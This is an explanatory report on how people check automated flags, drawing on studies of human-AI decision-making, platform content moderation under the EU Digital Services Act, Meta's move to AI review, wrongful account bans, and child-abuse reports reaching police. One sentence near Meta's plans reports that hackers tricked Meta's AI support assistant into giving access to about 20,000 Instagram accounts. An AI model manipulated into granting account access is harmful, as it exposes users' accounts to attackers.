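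To measure either one outside a laboratory, researchers need to know when the program was wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could do this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* because of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the program labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

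For a while, the program misread some facts about families as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what staff had seen and done, using records of 11,802 calls from before and after the program was introduced.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since investigators offered services to more than half of the underestimated families but only 15% of the others in that range. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

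Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. The drop shows that they recognised some of the mistakes, even though overriding the label meant going to a supervisor. But the county investigated only about 45% of calls overall, so a family labelled by mistake was still more likely than average to be investigated. For scores below the highest range, staff did not clearly distinguish calls scored too high from those scored correctly.

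A family that the program wrongly marks as high-risk has been falsely flagged, so the study is less reassuring about false flags than about missed cases. One possible reason for the difference is that missing a child in danger is a much worse mistake for the person who took the call than ordering an unnecessary visit. Also, the "right" score was the one the program would have produced with correct data, which may not have matched the child's true risk.

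De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well partly because they could still see the correct records that the program had misread. Staff also heard the call itself, had time to look things up and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they ask whether staff hired after the program arrived would do as well.

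### Distrusting a program and still being swayed by it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people prevent a biased program from discriminating. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

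A group of 460 people chose without help. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants didn't follow either program very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice, so the researchers call this algorithm aversion. The advice still affected whom they chose. Without a program, participants favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it became a preference for men. The generic program also led participants to discriminate against Italians.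 Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one.

A low rate of agreement with a program therefore doesn't prove that people are catching its mistakes. They may be overriding good and bad advice alike, as these participants did, while the advice still shifts the average decision toward what it recommends. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own policy-design team, concludes from the experiment that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

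Participants who said they preferred men or Germans tended to choose them, with or without a program. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people overrode the fair program in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic program more often when it agreed with them. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

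Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term *selective adherence* for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants followed predictions of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

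Another experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. Selective adherence may therefore depend on what people have recently been warned about. It is especially dangerous where a program makes more mistakes about a group that its users already distrust, because reviewers are then least likely to catch mistakes about the people the program most often gets wrong.

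### When a person makes the result worse

Single experiments like these can give conflicting results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the paper divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results varied. A value of 0.5 means that the averages were half a standard deviation apart.

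People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does with a flag, the shortfall was 0.27.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team whose work the review cites used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of them show the difference:

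| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know birds can tell when the AI misidentifies one. But people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice.

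This is a problem for organisations that say a system is more accurate than their staff and also that it is safe because staff check it. If the first claim is true, the staff's checks are likely to make decisions less accurate overall. Both claims can be true if staff know something the system doesn't, or if they are better on the cases where it fails.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure. It treats a missed thief and a wrongly accused customer as equally bad, but an organisation may reasonably accept more missed thieves in exchange for fewer false accusations. A reviewer who can only dismiss flags makes this trade. The review's average losses therefore don't prove that such a reviewer is useless, but they do show that organisations can't assume that adding a person improves the outcome. A trial should compare the person and program working together against each working alone.

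The experiments varied widely, and the tasks researchers choose to study may not be typical of how organisations use AI. But more than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, and most flagging schemes are also described as working this way.

### Getting used to one answer

How often a flag is right also affects how well people check it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This higher miss rate for rare items is called the *prevalence effect*. People who rarely find what they are looking for stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they answer yes.

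The effect helps explain why watching raw camera footage is so unproductive. A program can help by passing on a smaller set of cases in which real targets are more common, though they may still be a minority. In the earlier example of a million people, only 8% of flags were right, so a reviewer could be correct 92% of the time by dismissing every flag. A reviewer who had learned this from experience would probably miss some of the guilty people the program had flagged.

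A more precise program reverses the danger. Wrong flags become rare, so workers are less likely to catch each one. In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) had people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants failed to notice different people more often when most of the pairs matched. A shop worker whose last 50 alerts were all correct is in a similar position when the next one flags the wrong person.

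A reviewer's overall accuracy may not show either kind of lapse. To find out whether the reviewer is checking anything, an organisation has to look separately at how the reviewer handles wrong flags.

### Newer AI models

Most of these experiments used programs that gave a score, a label or a short prediction. Language models can also write a plausible reason for a flag, which might help people check it or simply persuade them. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, which includes language models, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

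The overall pattern has not changed. People with generative AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. That loss was 0.23 in the earlier review, but the two figures come from different experiments and their margins of error overlap, so they don't establish that people have become worse at working with AI.

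In the newer review, crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee, gained less from AI than other participants did. People gained more when the AI gave an explanation, whereas the earlier review had found no significant effect of explanations. But the newer finding compares people using AI with people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong. Studies that included explanations may also have differed in other ways. Most of the 420 papers were about work other than checking flags, and the researchers checked only small samples of what their agents had extracted.

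*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on a task much closer to flagging. EU law requires social networks to let users report illegal posts, and a report has to explain why the post is illegal. In the experiment, 450 people each reviewed 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law, and chose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. One group had no help, a second had an assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it, and a third had an assistant that set out arguments for and against several provisions without selecting any.

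For each person with an assistant, the AI was set up to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The wrong answer might be a similar offence, an overly broad one or something irrelevant. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw one recommendation, and their wrong answers were closer to the correct law. The single recommendation made people faster when it was right. But it did not improve the reasons they wrote in their reports, and in some cases the reasons were worse than those of people with no help.

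A fluent explanation of one answer can therefore be a poor safeguard. It appears to give the reader something to check, but the reader still has to think of the alternatives unaided. Arguments for several answers make people do more of the comparison themselves, which takes longer. The participants were choosing between laws, and the experiment did not test whether people would clear an innocent post that the AI had flagged. Its results are still consistent with the older research.

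Confidence figures can also be unreliable. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a set of tests for language models that moderate content, found that every model it examined was overconfident. Two of the models, Llama and OLMo, made opposite errors, with one flagging too many harmless posts and the other missing harmful ones. Human review also helped some models far more than others. Overconfidence matters when a platform sends people only the posts its model is unsure about, because they would never see a mistake the model made with high confidence.

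### What separates good checking from bad

The studies differ most clearly in whether people had information that the program lacked. Allegheny's staff had the call and the correct records. The recruiters and bankers saw only the characteristics that the researchers had collected for the program and the program's grades. They could disagree with a recommendation but had no way to find out that it was wrong. A shop worker who compares a customer with the picture in an alert is in a position closer to the recruiters', because the program used the same picture. The worker can still catch a wrong match by looking at the customer's face, which shows more than a camera image.

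Only skill at the task itself helped. Nearly half of the recruiters and bankers had more than five years' experience, and over half often used decision-support software at work. Neither gave them an obvious advantage in guessing how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes. Similarly, years of working in a shop may teach someone little about matching unfamiliar faces, even if they teach a lot about theft.

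People in a hurry have less time to look for other evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on a program. People may therefore be less likely to catch mistakes when an alert arrives while a suspect is walking through a shop, or when moderators have to meet a target for speed.

The effect of feedback is harder to assess because none of these field studies varied it. The recruiters and bankers complained that they never learned whether they or the program had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. Wikipedia's volunteers can see when another editor reverses their decision, but many enforcers get no such correction. If a customer leaves quietly after a wrongful accusation, the worker may count the alert as a success.

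High stakes can make people more careful, but they also affect which mistakes people try to avoid. Allegheny's staff took great care not to miss children at risk and were less successful at sparing families unnecessary visits. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people show less automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions. But a person who will be blamed for ignoring a correct flag, and not for acting on a wrong one, has a reason to accept every flag.

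Laboratory participants differ from loosely supervised enforcers in most of these respects. They are usually students, crowd workers or professionals who spend a short time on a task and know they are being studied. The AI may be wrong half the time, as it was for the illegal posts in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, so participants have more chances to notice its mistakes than someone who sees one wrong alert a month. They don't have to work through thousands of cases or confront anyone in person. Some of these differences probably make laboratory results too optimistic. Others may make them too pessimistic, since someone making a real accusation might take more care than someone doing a task for a few euros.

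The field studies are more realistic, but their participants had support that many enforcers lack. Allegheny's staff had training, supervisors and access to official records. Wikipedia's volunteers are the nearest match because they have no boss, but they work in public and any other editor can restore what they delete. A neighbour who receives a suspicious clip has no records to consult, and nobody can undo an accusation made in person.

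## Who reviews what the large platforms' software flags?

Social networks restrict posts on a scale that Wikipedia's volunteers never face. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful material, requires large platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they restrict a post or an account. The eight largest social networks sent 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, about 40 a second (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

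### From upload to appeal

A platform usually checks a new post in two ways. Matching software compares it with stored copies of banned material, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. A *classifier*, a program trained on posts that people have judged, scores how likely the post is to break a rule.

Many platforms then apply two thresholds, for example 0.95 and 0.6. The software removes a post that scores 0.97 without anyone looking at it. A post that scores 0.7 joins a queue for human review, often with the most harmful or fastest-spreading posts first. A post that scores 0.3 stays up unless users report it, in which case it may also join the queue.

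When the software makes an error with high confidence, a human reviewer therefore has no chance to notice it until the author appeals. Even then, the platform may use software to handle the appeal.

Public records don't reliably show how often a person is involved. TikTok marked 91% of its entries in the EU database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its entries as manual but dated the decisions to the same day as the posts, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their transparency reports for the same six months but marked no database entries as fully automated.

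### Contractors and volunteers

Many of the people who review flagged content work for outside firms. Meta has paid moderators from companies such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

In one respect, these contractors are supervised more closely than anyone else in this section. Their managers typically recheck a sample of each moderator's decisions and score how often they agree with them. This catches carelessness, but it measures agreement with the manager's reading of the rules. If both miss the same joke in an unfamiliar dialect, the moderator's decision is scored as correct. Moderators also can't change the thresholds or the image banks, so they can't stop a wrong flag from recurring.

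Volunteer moderators run Reddit's forums, Facebook groups and many Discord servers. They write local rules, set up simple filters that hold back certain posts, such as those from new accounts, and review the held posts in their spare time. Nobody routinely samples their decisions, and the platform tends to step in only when a whole community breaks platform-wide rules or members complain loudly enough. But volunteers know their community's jokes, feuds and regulars. Similar knowledge helped Allegheny's hotline staff catch their program's mistakes.

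Volunteer moderators can judge their members' posts, but they cannot overrule the platform's own enforcement. TechRound reports that in June 2025 Meta admitted it had wrongly removed some Facebook groups. The volunteers who ran those groups could not overrule the company's decision.

### Trusted flaggers

Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators can accredit organisations as *trusted flaggers* for a particular kind of illegal content. Trusted flaggers look for illegal posts that a platform has missed, but don't review the platform's own flags. The platform must deal with their reports before those of ordinary users, and it decides what to do about the posts.

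For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations in late 2025, when 46 organisations held the status. One had spent six or seven months and more than 200 working hours on its application. Accreditation brought no money. Applicants also have to show that they take little or no funding from platforms, so the companies that benefit from the work can't easily pay for it. One organisation gave the job to "whoever has time".

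Much of that time goes on paperwork. Staff have to find a post, save evidence, write a legal explanation, submit it and record how long the platform takes to respond. Meta's form accepted 20 web addresses at a time. Another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour. Participants also described pages that reappeared after the platform took them down, one of them three times.

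Some of the organisations use AI tools to search platforms and list suspect posts, which staff then check. One requires two people to assess each post. One participant suspected that the platforms' replies were automated. If so, staff at an underfunded outside organisation may be the only people who assess a post before the platform answers the complaint about it.

Formally, regulators supervise trusted flaggers fairly closely. The organisations must publish annual reports and can lose their status if their notices are inaccurate. But the public record of their work is poor. One participant found perhaps ten of its reports in the EU database after making several times as many. Trujillo and colleagues found a similar gap at YouTube, which reported 84 actions prompted by trusted flaggers in its transparency report but only one in the database.

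The eight platforms reported taking about 3,500 actions prompted by trusted flaggers in the second half of 2025, and almost 800 million on their own initiative. Trusted flaggers may still matter a great deal for particular kinds of illegal content, but they can't serve as a general check on the software. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed the seven organisations that chose to take part and did not speak to platforms or regulators, so the interviews give only one side.

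### Raters of community notes

A community note leaves a post up and adds a correction or some context below it. On X, volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate how helpful they are. A simple majority vote would favour whichever political side had more raters, so X uses a published formula that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

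rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates these quantities from the ratings. A rater's viewpoint and a note's slant can each be positive or negative, so their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. If one side loves a note and the other hates it, the product accounts for most of the ratings, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because slant can't explain that agreement. X shows the note once the score passes a threshold.

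Since 2025 X has also let AI programs write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear, so they now in effect review machine output. The raters are unpaid and nobody checks their individual ratings. The formula offers some protection against shared mistakes, because people with opposing views are less likely to be fooled by the same partisan claim. It protects less against an error that appeals to both sides, such as a wrong date in a fluent explanation. AI can also draft notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, so raters may have less time for each one.

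Meta announced in January 2025 that it would follow X and stop using outside fact-checkers, as Social Media Today recounts. The change began in the United States and moved fact-checking from paid professionals, who published their findings under their own names, to volunteers whose influence depends on a formula.

### Meta's plan to replace outside reviewers

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would hand much of its content review to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. The new tools use large language models, which can apply a written rule to a post and take its context into account.

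Meta has a reasonable case. Contractors get tired, disagree with one another and spend their days viewing graphic material. According to the company, the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. They can also combine clues that look harmless individually. In one example, the AI detected an account theft that a person might have missed, after someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile.

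The most impressive result is for posts that solicit sex. Meta reports that in early tests the AI caught twice as many of these as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Suppose the teams removed 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals were wrong. If the error rate means the share of removals that are wrong, the AI would correctly remove 1,800 posts rather than 900, and wrongly remove about 75 rather than 100. Putting a less accurate contractor back into that process would probably make it worse, based on experiments that combined people with AI.

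However, Meta did not define the rate of mistakes, or publish how many posts it tested or how it decided which answers were right. Its other results are harder to interpret because they cover what the AI caught but not the people it wrongly flagged. The AI stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had found, cut views of scam adverts and other seriously harmful adverts by 7%, and reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. A program that deleted every account with a celebrity's name would also reduce those reports, but it would delete the accounts of fans and people who share the name.

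Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's safeguards. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, switches over only when the AI has consistently done better than existing methods, and monitors the results afterwards. People still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the final decision on appeals against account bans. These precautions are sensible, but a model that learns from reviewers' decisions may also learn their mistakes, and comparing it with similar reviewers would not reveal those mistakes.

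Meta is also changing how it measures what its enforcement misses. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help estimate how much rule-breaking content people see. If that AI shares a blind spot with the AI that removes posts, Meta could miss both the posts and the evidence that its enforcement failed.

The change moved faster than the March announcement had suggested. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a June Financial Times report that AI was already handling 50% of review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of 2026. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target covered specific content formats. Hutchinson's headline refers to staff, but automating 90% of tasks would not necessarily replace 90% of staff, because the remaining tasks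 may take the longest.

Hutchinson also describes how hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. This was a customer-service failure rather than a moderation error, but banned users may have to deal with the same kind of assistant when they ask for help.

### What the error figures measure

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeals, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These European Commission figures, reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), are the largest published, and they show that wrongful restrictions are a substantial problem in absolute numbers.

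It does not follow that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. People who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts a platform restricts. Take two imaginary platforms that each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 300 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 150 | 150 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 350 | 350 |
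| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Share of all removals that are wrong | 3% | 10% |

The two platforms' appeal figures are identical, but Platform B makes more than three times as many mistakes. Most of the people it wrongs don't appeal, perhaps because they don't know how or don't expect it to help. Real platforms also decide some appeals wrongly, upholding some mistakes and reversing some correct decisions.

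Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body if they disagree with the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers one such body from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Most of those cases were about posts that platforms had left up:

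| What the platform did | Cases in which the Centre saw the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% figure is therefore mainly evidence of missed violations. Campaign groups sent in more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, often in batches about hate speech in a particular language. They had good reason to choose clear examples, so the figure doesn't show how often platforms mishandle ordinary reports.

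The Centre also made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of its total, in which it ruled for the user because the platform had not sent the content within 30 days. Including these would put users' success rate at 88%, but the Centre does not judge who was right when it decides by default.

Most of the defaults were about suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The 35% is therefore weak evidence about suspensions in general, because it covers only about 3% of the disputes and nobody outside the platforms knows how typical those are. The Centre's decisions are also not binding, so winning a dispute may not change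 anything for the user.

Platforms can check a random sample of their decisions, so their own measurements don't depend on who chooses to appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals, meaning the share that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The second figure sounds better because it includes all the posts Meta never touched. The first is more relevant to someone whose post was removed, and it means that about one removal in ten was a mistake. People post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and even 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

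These averages can hide short failures. Meta later disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a brief period at the end of 2025.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated systems are. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results for the second half of 2025, including these:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
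|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its system for users' posts missed nearly every violation and was still 98.9% accurate, which can happen when violations are rare. The figures for adverts are so different that the two teams may not have been measuring the same thing.

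Facebook's precision here is higher than the figure of just over 90% in its quarterly report. The two figures may cover different things, since the first is for automated systems in the EU and the second is for all removals worldwide. Facebook decides which decisions count as correct for both figures. Neither figure gives the share of account bans that are wrong, although losing an account usually harms a person more than losing a post.

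### The child-exploitation bans of 2025

In 2025 Meta accused many people of sexually exploiting children and banned them from Facebook and Instagram, though they denied it. TechRound reports that more than 500 contacted the BBC, and The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reports that over 36,000 signed a petition. The banned users had lost family photographs, customers and business pages, and some feared that the police would come.

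These complaints are useful as evidence of what happened to people after a mistake, but they can't show how often Meta made one. Most of the bans may have been justified. The company announced in July that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children, and the 500 people who complained equal less than 0.1% of that number.

CTV News reports that a 21-year-old woman in Texas learned which policy she had supposedly broken, but not which post was at issue. She guessed that the software had misread a picture of her and a 21-year-old friend in bikinis. If she was right, proof of her friend's age could have settled the matter, but she had no way of knowing she needed it.

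A man spent a month appealing an Instagram ban. Slashdot, quoting the BBC, reports that a human moderator checked his case in June and agreed with the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and emailed him that he had done nothing wrong. The human review had confirmed the software's mistake, and Meta has not explained why. The moderator may have seen the same ambiguous material as the software, already labelled as child exploitation, and clearing a real abuser would have been a far worse error than upholding a wrongful ban.

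Paying did not reliably help either. The Annapurna Express, also citing the BBC, reports that users often needed a paid subscription, Meta Verified, to speak to a person.

Questions from journalists worked better. Both the Texan woman and another woman, who had lost the page for her dress shop, got their accounts back after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. The press office evidently had access to someone who could reverse a ban, but reversals didn't always last. Five minutes after the shop owner got her accounts back, Instagram suspended her personal account again. The man who had received the apology lost his Instagram account a second time, along with his Facebook account, within hours of the BBC's enquiry. Facebook restored his account two days later, but Instagram did not. Staff may have restored the accounts without clearing whatever had triggered the bans, much as successful appeals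 had restored copies of the Colombian cartoon while the original stayed in the image bank.

Bans could also affect relatives. WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram* reports that when Meta permanently disabled an Atlanta mother's accounts, it disabled her teenage daughter's too.

Outside bodies offered little help. Appeals Centre Europe serves only people in the EU and does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it could not hear many of the most damaging accusations. The Oversight Board took up its first case on how Meta disables accounts only in the second half of 2025. In its June 2026 report, the Board raised "due process concerns" (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). It also criticised Meta Verified for promising round-the-clock support without giving banned users an effective way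 to recover their accounts (InternetUA, 2026, *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень*). Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations.

Complaints about bans continued after Meta moved towards AI, although outsiders can't tell which bans the new systems caused. In July 2026 InternetUA, citing The New York Times, described an English-teaching page with almost a million followers that Meta had banned for alleged fraud. Meta did not identify the offending post and rejected the appeal. In October it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often affect queer and progressive accounts.

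The same month, InternetUA's *Meta заблокувала жінці Facebook та Instagram із 20 роками цифрових спогадів* (2026) described a woman who had lost 20 years of photographs and messages when Meta blocked her Facebook and Instagram accounts. She paid for faster support but reached only chatbots, and within minutes of appealing, she received a message that the case was closed. Seven months earlier, Meta had promised that people would make the final decision on appeals like hers.

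## What happens when platforms' automatic reports reach the police?

Some of the people Meta banned over child exploitation in 2025 feared that the police would come, and US law makes that fear realistic. An American company that becomes aware of an apparent image of child sexual abuse must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit whose CyberTipline collects these reports and passes them to the police. Large platforms search for such images with software, so a report often begins with an automatic flag.

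### One report from upload to arrest

Judge Thacker's opinion in *United States v. Lowers* (2026) traces one such report. In September 2019 someone opened a Google account, uploaded 156 files to its online storage and never used the account again. Within days, Google's software had matched all 156 files to its database of known abuse images. A Google reviewer opened 31 of them and decided that each showed abuse. Google then sent all 156 files to NCMEC and noted which ones a person had viewed.

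An NCMEC employee opened the same 31 files, traced the internet connection to Bedford County, Virginia, and forwarded the report to the sheriff's office there. The report sat for almost six months before an investigator asked the internet provider whose connection it was. The provider named a household in Chesapeake, in a different part of the state. A Chesapeake detective opened three files that nobody had viewed, got a warrant for the Google account and watched the house for four months.

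In October 2020, police searched the home of a couple with children aged 8 and 13, seized ten devices and found nothing. The husband mentioned that a 21-year-old son, Nico Lowers, had recently moved to North Carolina. Officers there found abuse videos on Lowers's phone and hundreds of images on his storage drives. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years.

The flag was correct, but police first searched the home of people who did not have the images. A report identifies an account and an internet connection, and police still have to work out who was using them.

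Many reports go from NCMEC to a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force, which passes them to local police. Sometimes nobody looks at the files before the police do. Judge Pan (2026), in *United States v. Johnson*, describes 19 reports that Google's software sent about a man in Washington, DC. NCMEC's computers made some automatic enquiries and forwarded the reports to a task force in Virginia, which referred them to the Washington police. The detective who opened three or four of the videos was the first person in the chain to see any of them.

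The people at each stage have different powers to stop a report:

| Stage | Can they drop it? |
|---|---|
| Platform, before it finds anything | Yes. Federal law does not require it to scan |
| Platform, after a flag | Only if it decides that the file does not appear to show abuse |
| NCMEC | No. It can give a report low priority, but it makes every report available to the police |
| Task force or local police | Yes. They can close a report, pass it on or leave it in a queue |

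If a platform skips its own review, the police are therefore the first people who can stop a wrong report.

### Known images and new ones

Platforms look for abuse images with matching software and classifiers, the same two tools they use on other posts. The simplest matching software uses an exact hash, which changes if even one pixel does. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) collects estimates of the chance that two different files share a hash, ranging from less than one in a billion to one in 9.2 quintillion. False matches are therefore extremely rare, but offenders can avoid detection by altering the file slightly.

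Looser matching also finds altered copies. Pan explains that Google's video tool flags a file if any part of it matches part of a known video, even if someone has slightly modified the video or mixed it with other footage. This makes the tool harder to evade, but looser matching can also link two different files.

If an image is listed by mistake, both kinds of matching repeat the error. As a safeguard, analysts review an image or video at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, the list had 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies were using it, so a mistake that got past the analysts could spread much further than the one involving the Colombian cartoon.

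Platforms use classifiers to look for pictures that nobody has reported before, which matching cannot find. Such a picture may show a child whose abuse is still going on. But classifiers can mistake a family's bath-time photograph for abuse, or a young adult for a child. Human review is more useful here than after an exact match because no person has already judged the image.

A match can also be right about the picture and wrong about the suspect, for example if someone hacked the account that sent it.

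### A million false reports from Amazon

Amazon's reports for 2025 show that a low threshold can produce mostly false reports, even when the software looks only for known images. The company scanned public web pages before using them to train AI models. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images, and that its staff had later confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.6% were false. Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) says a spokesperson had already told reporters that the company chose "an over-inclusive threshold".

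Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, the software wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800, and a larger total would make that rate lower. But real abuse images were so rare in the data that they made up just 0.4% of the items it flagged.

None of the reports gave the police a suspect or anything else to act on, because Amazon had designed the system not to keep information about the content or the people connected with it. But the false reports did mislead the public. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how news coverage presented reports about training data as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon has since retracted the 1,093,671 false reports.

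### What the police receive

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies. It sorts them into *referrals*, which contain enough information for the police, and *informational* reports, which either lack that information or concern viral images that many people have already reported. NCMEC says it made more than 18.8 million referrals and labeled more than 4.5 million reports informational. Those two counts add up to about two million more than the total, so neither can be read as a share of it.

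About 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC could link 1.9 million to a particular state. It escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. NCMEC uses a simple kind of AI triage to help find them. Once analysts have labelled an image, software recognises later copies, which leaves staff more time for new material. More than half of the images companies sent in 2025 were duplicates.

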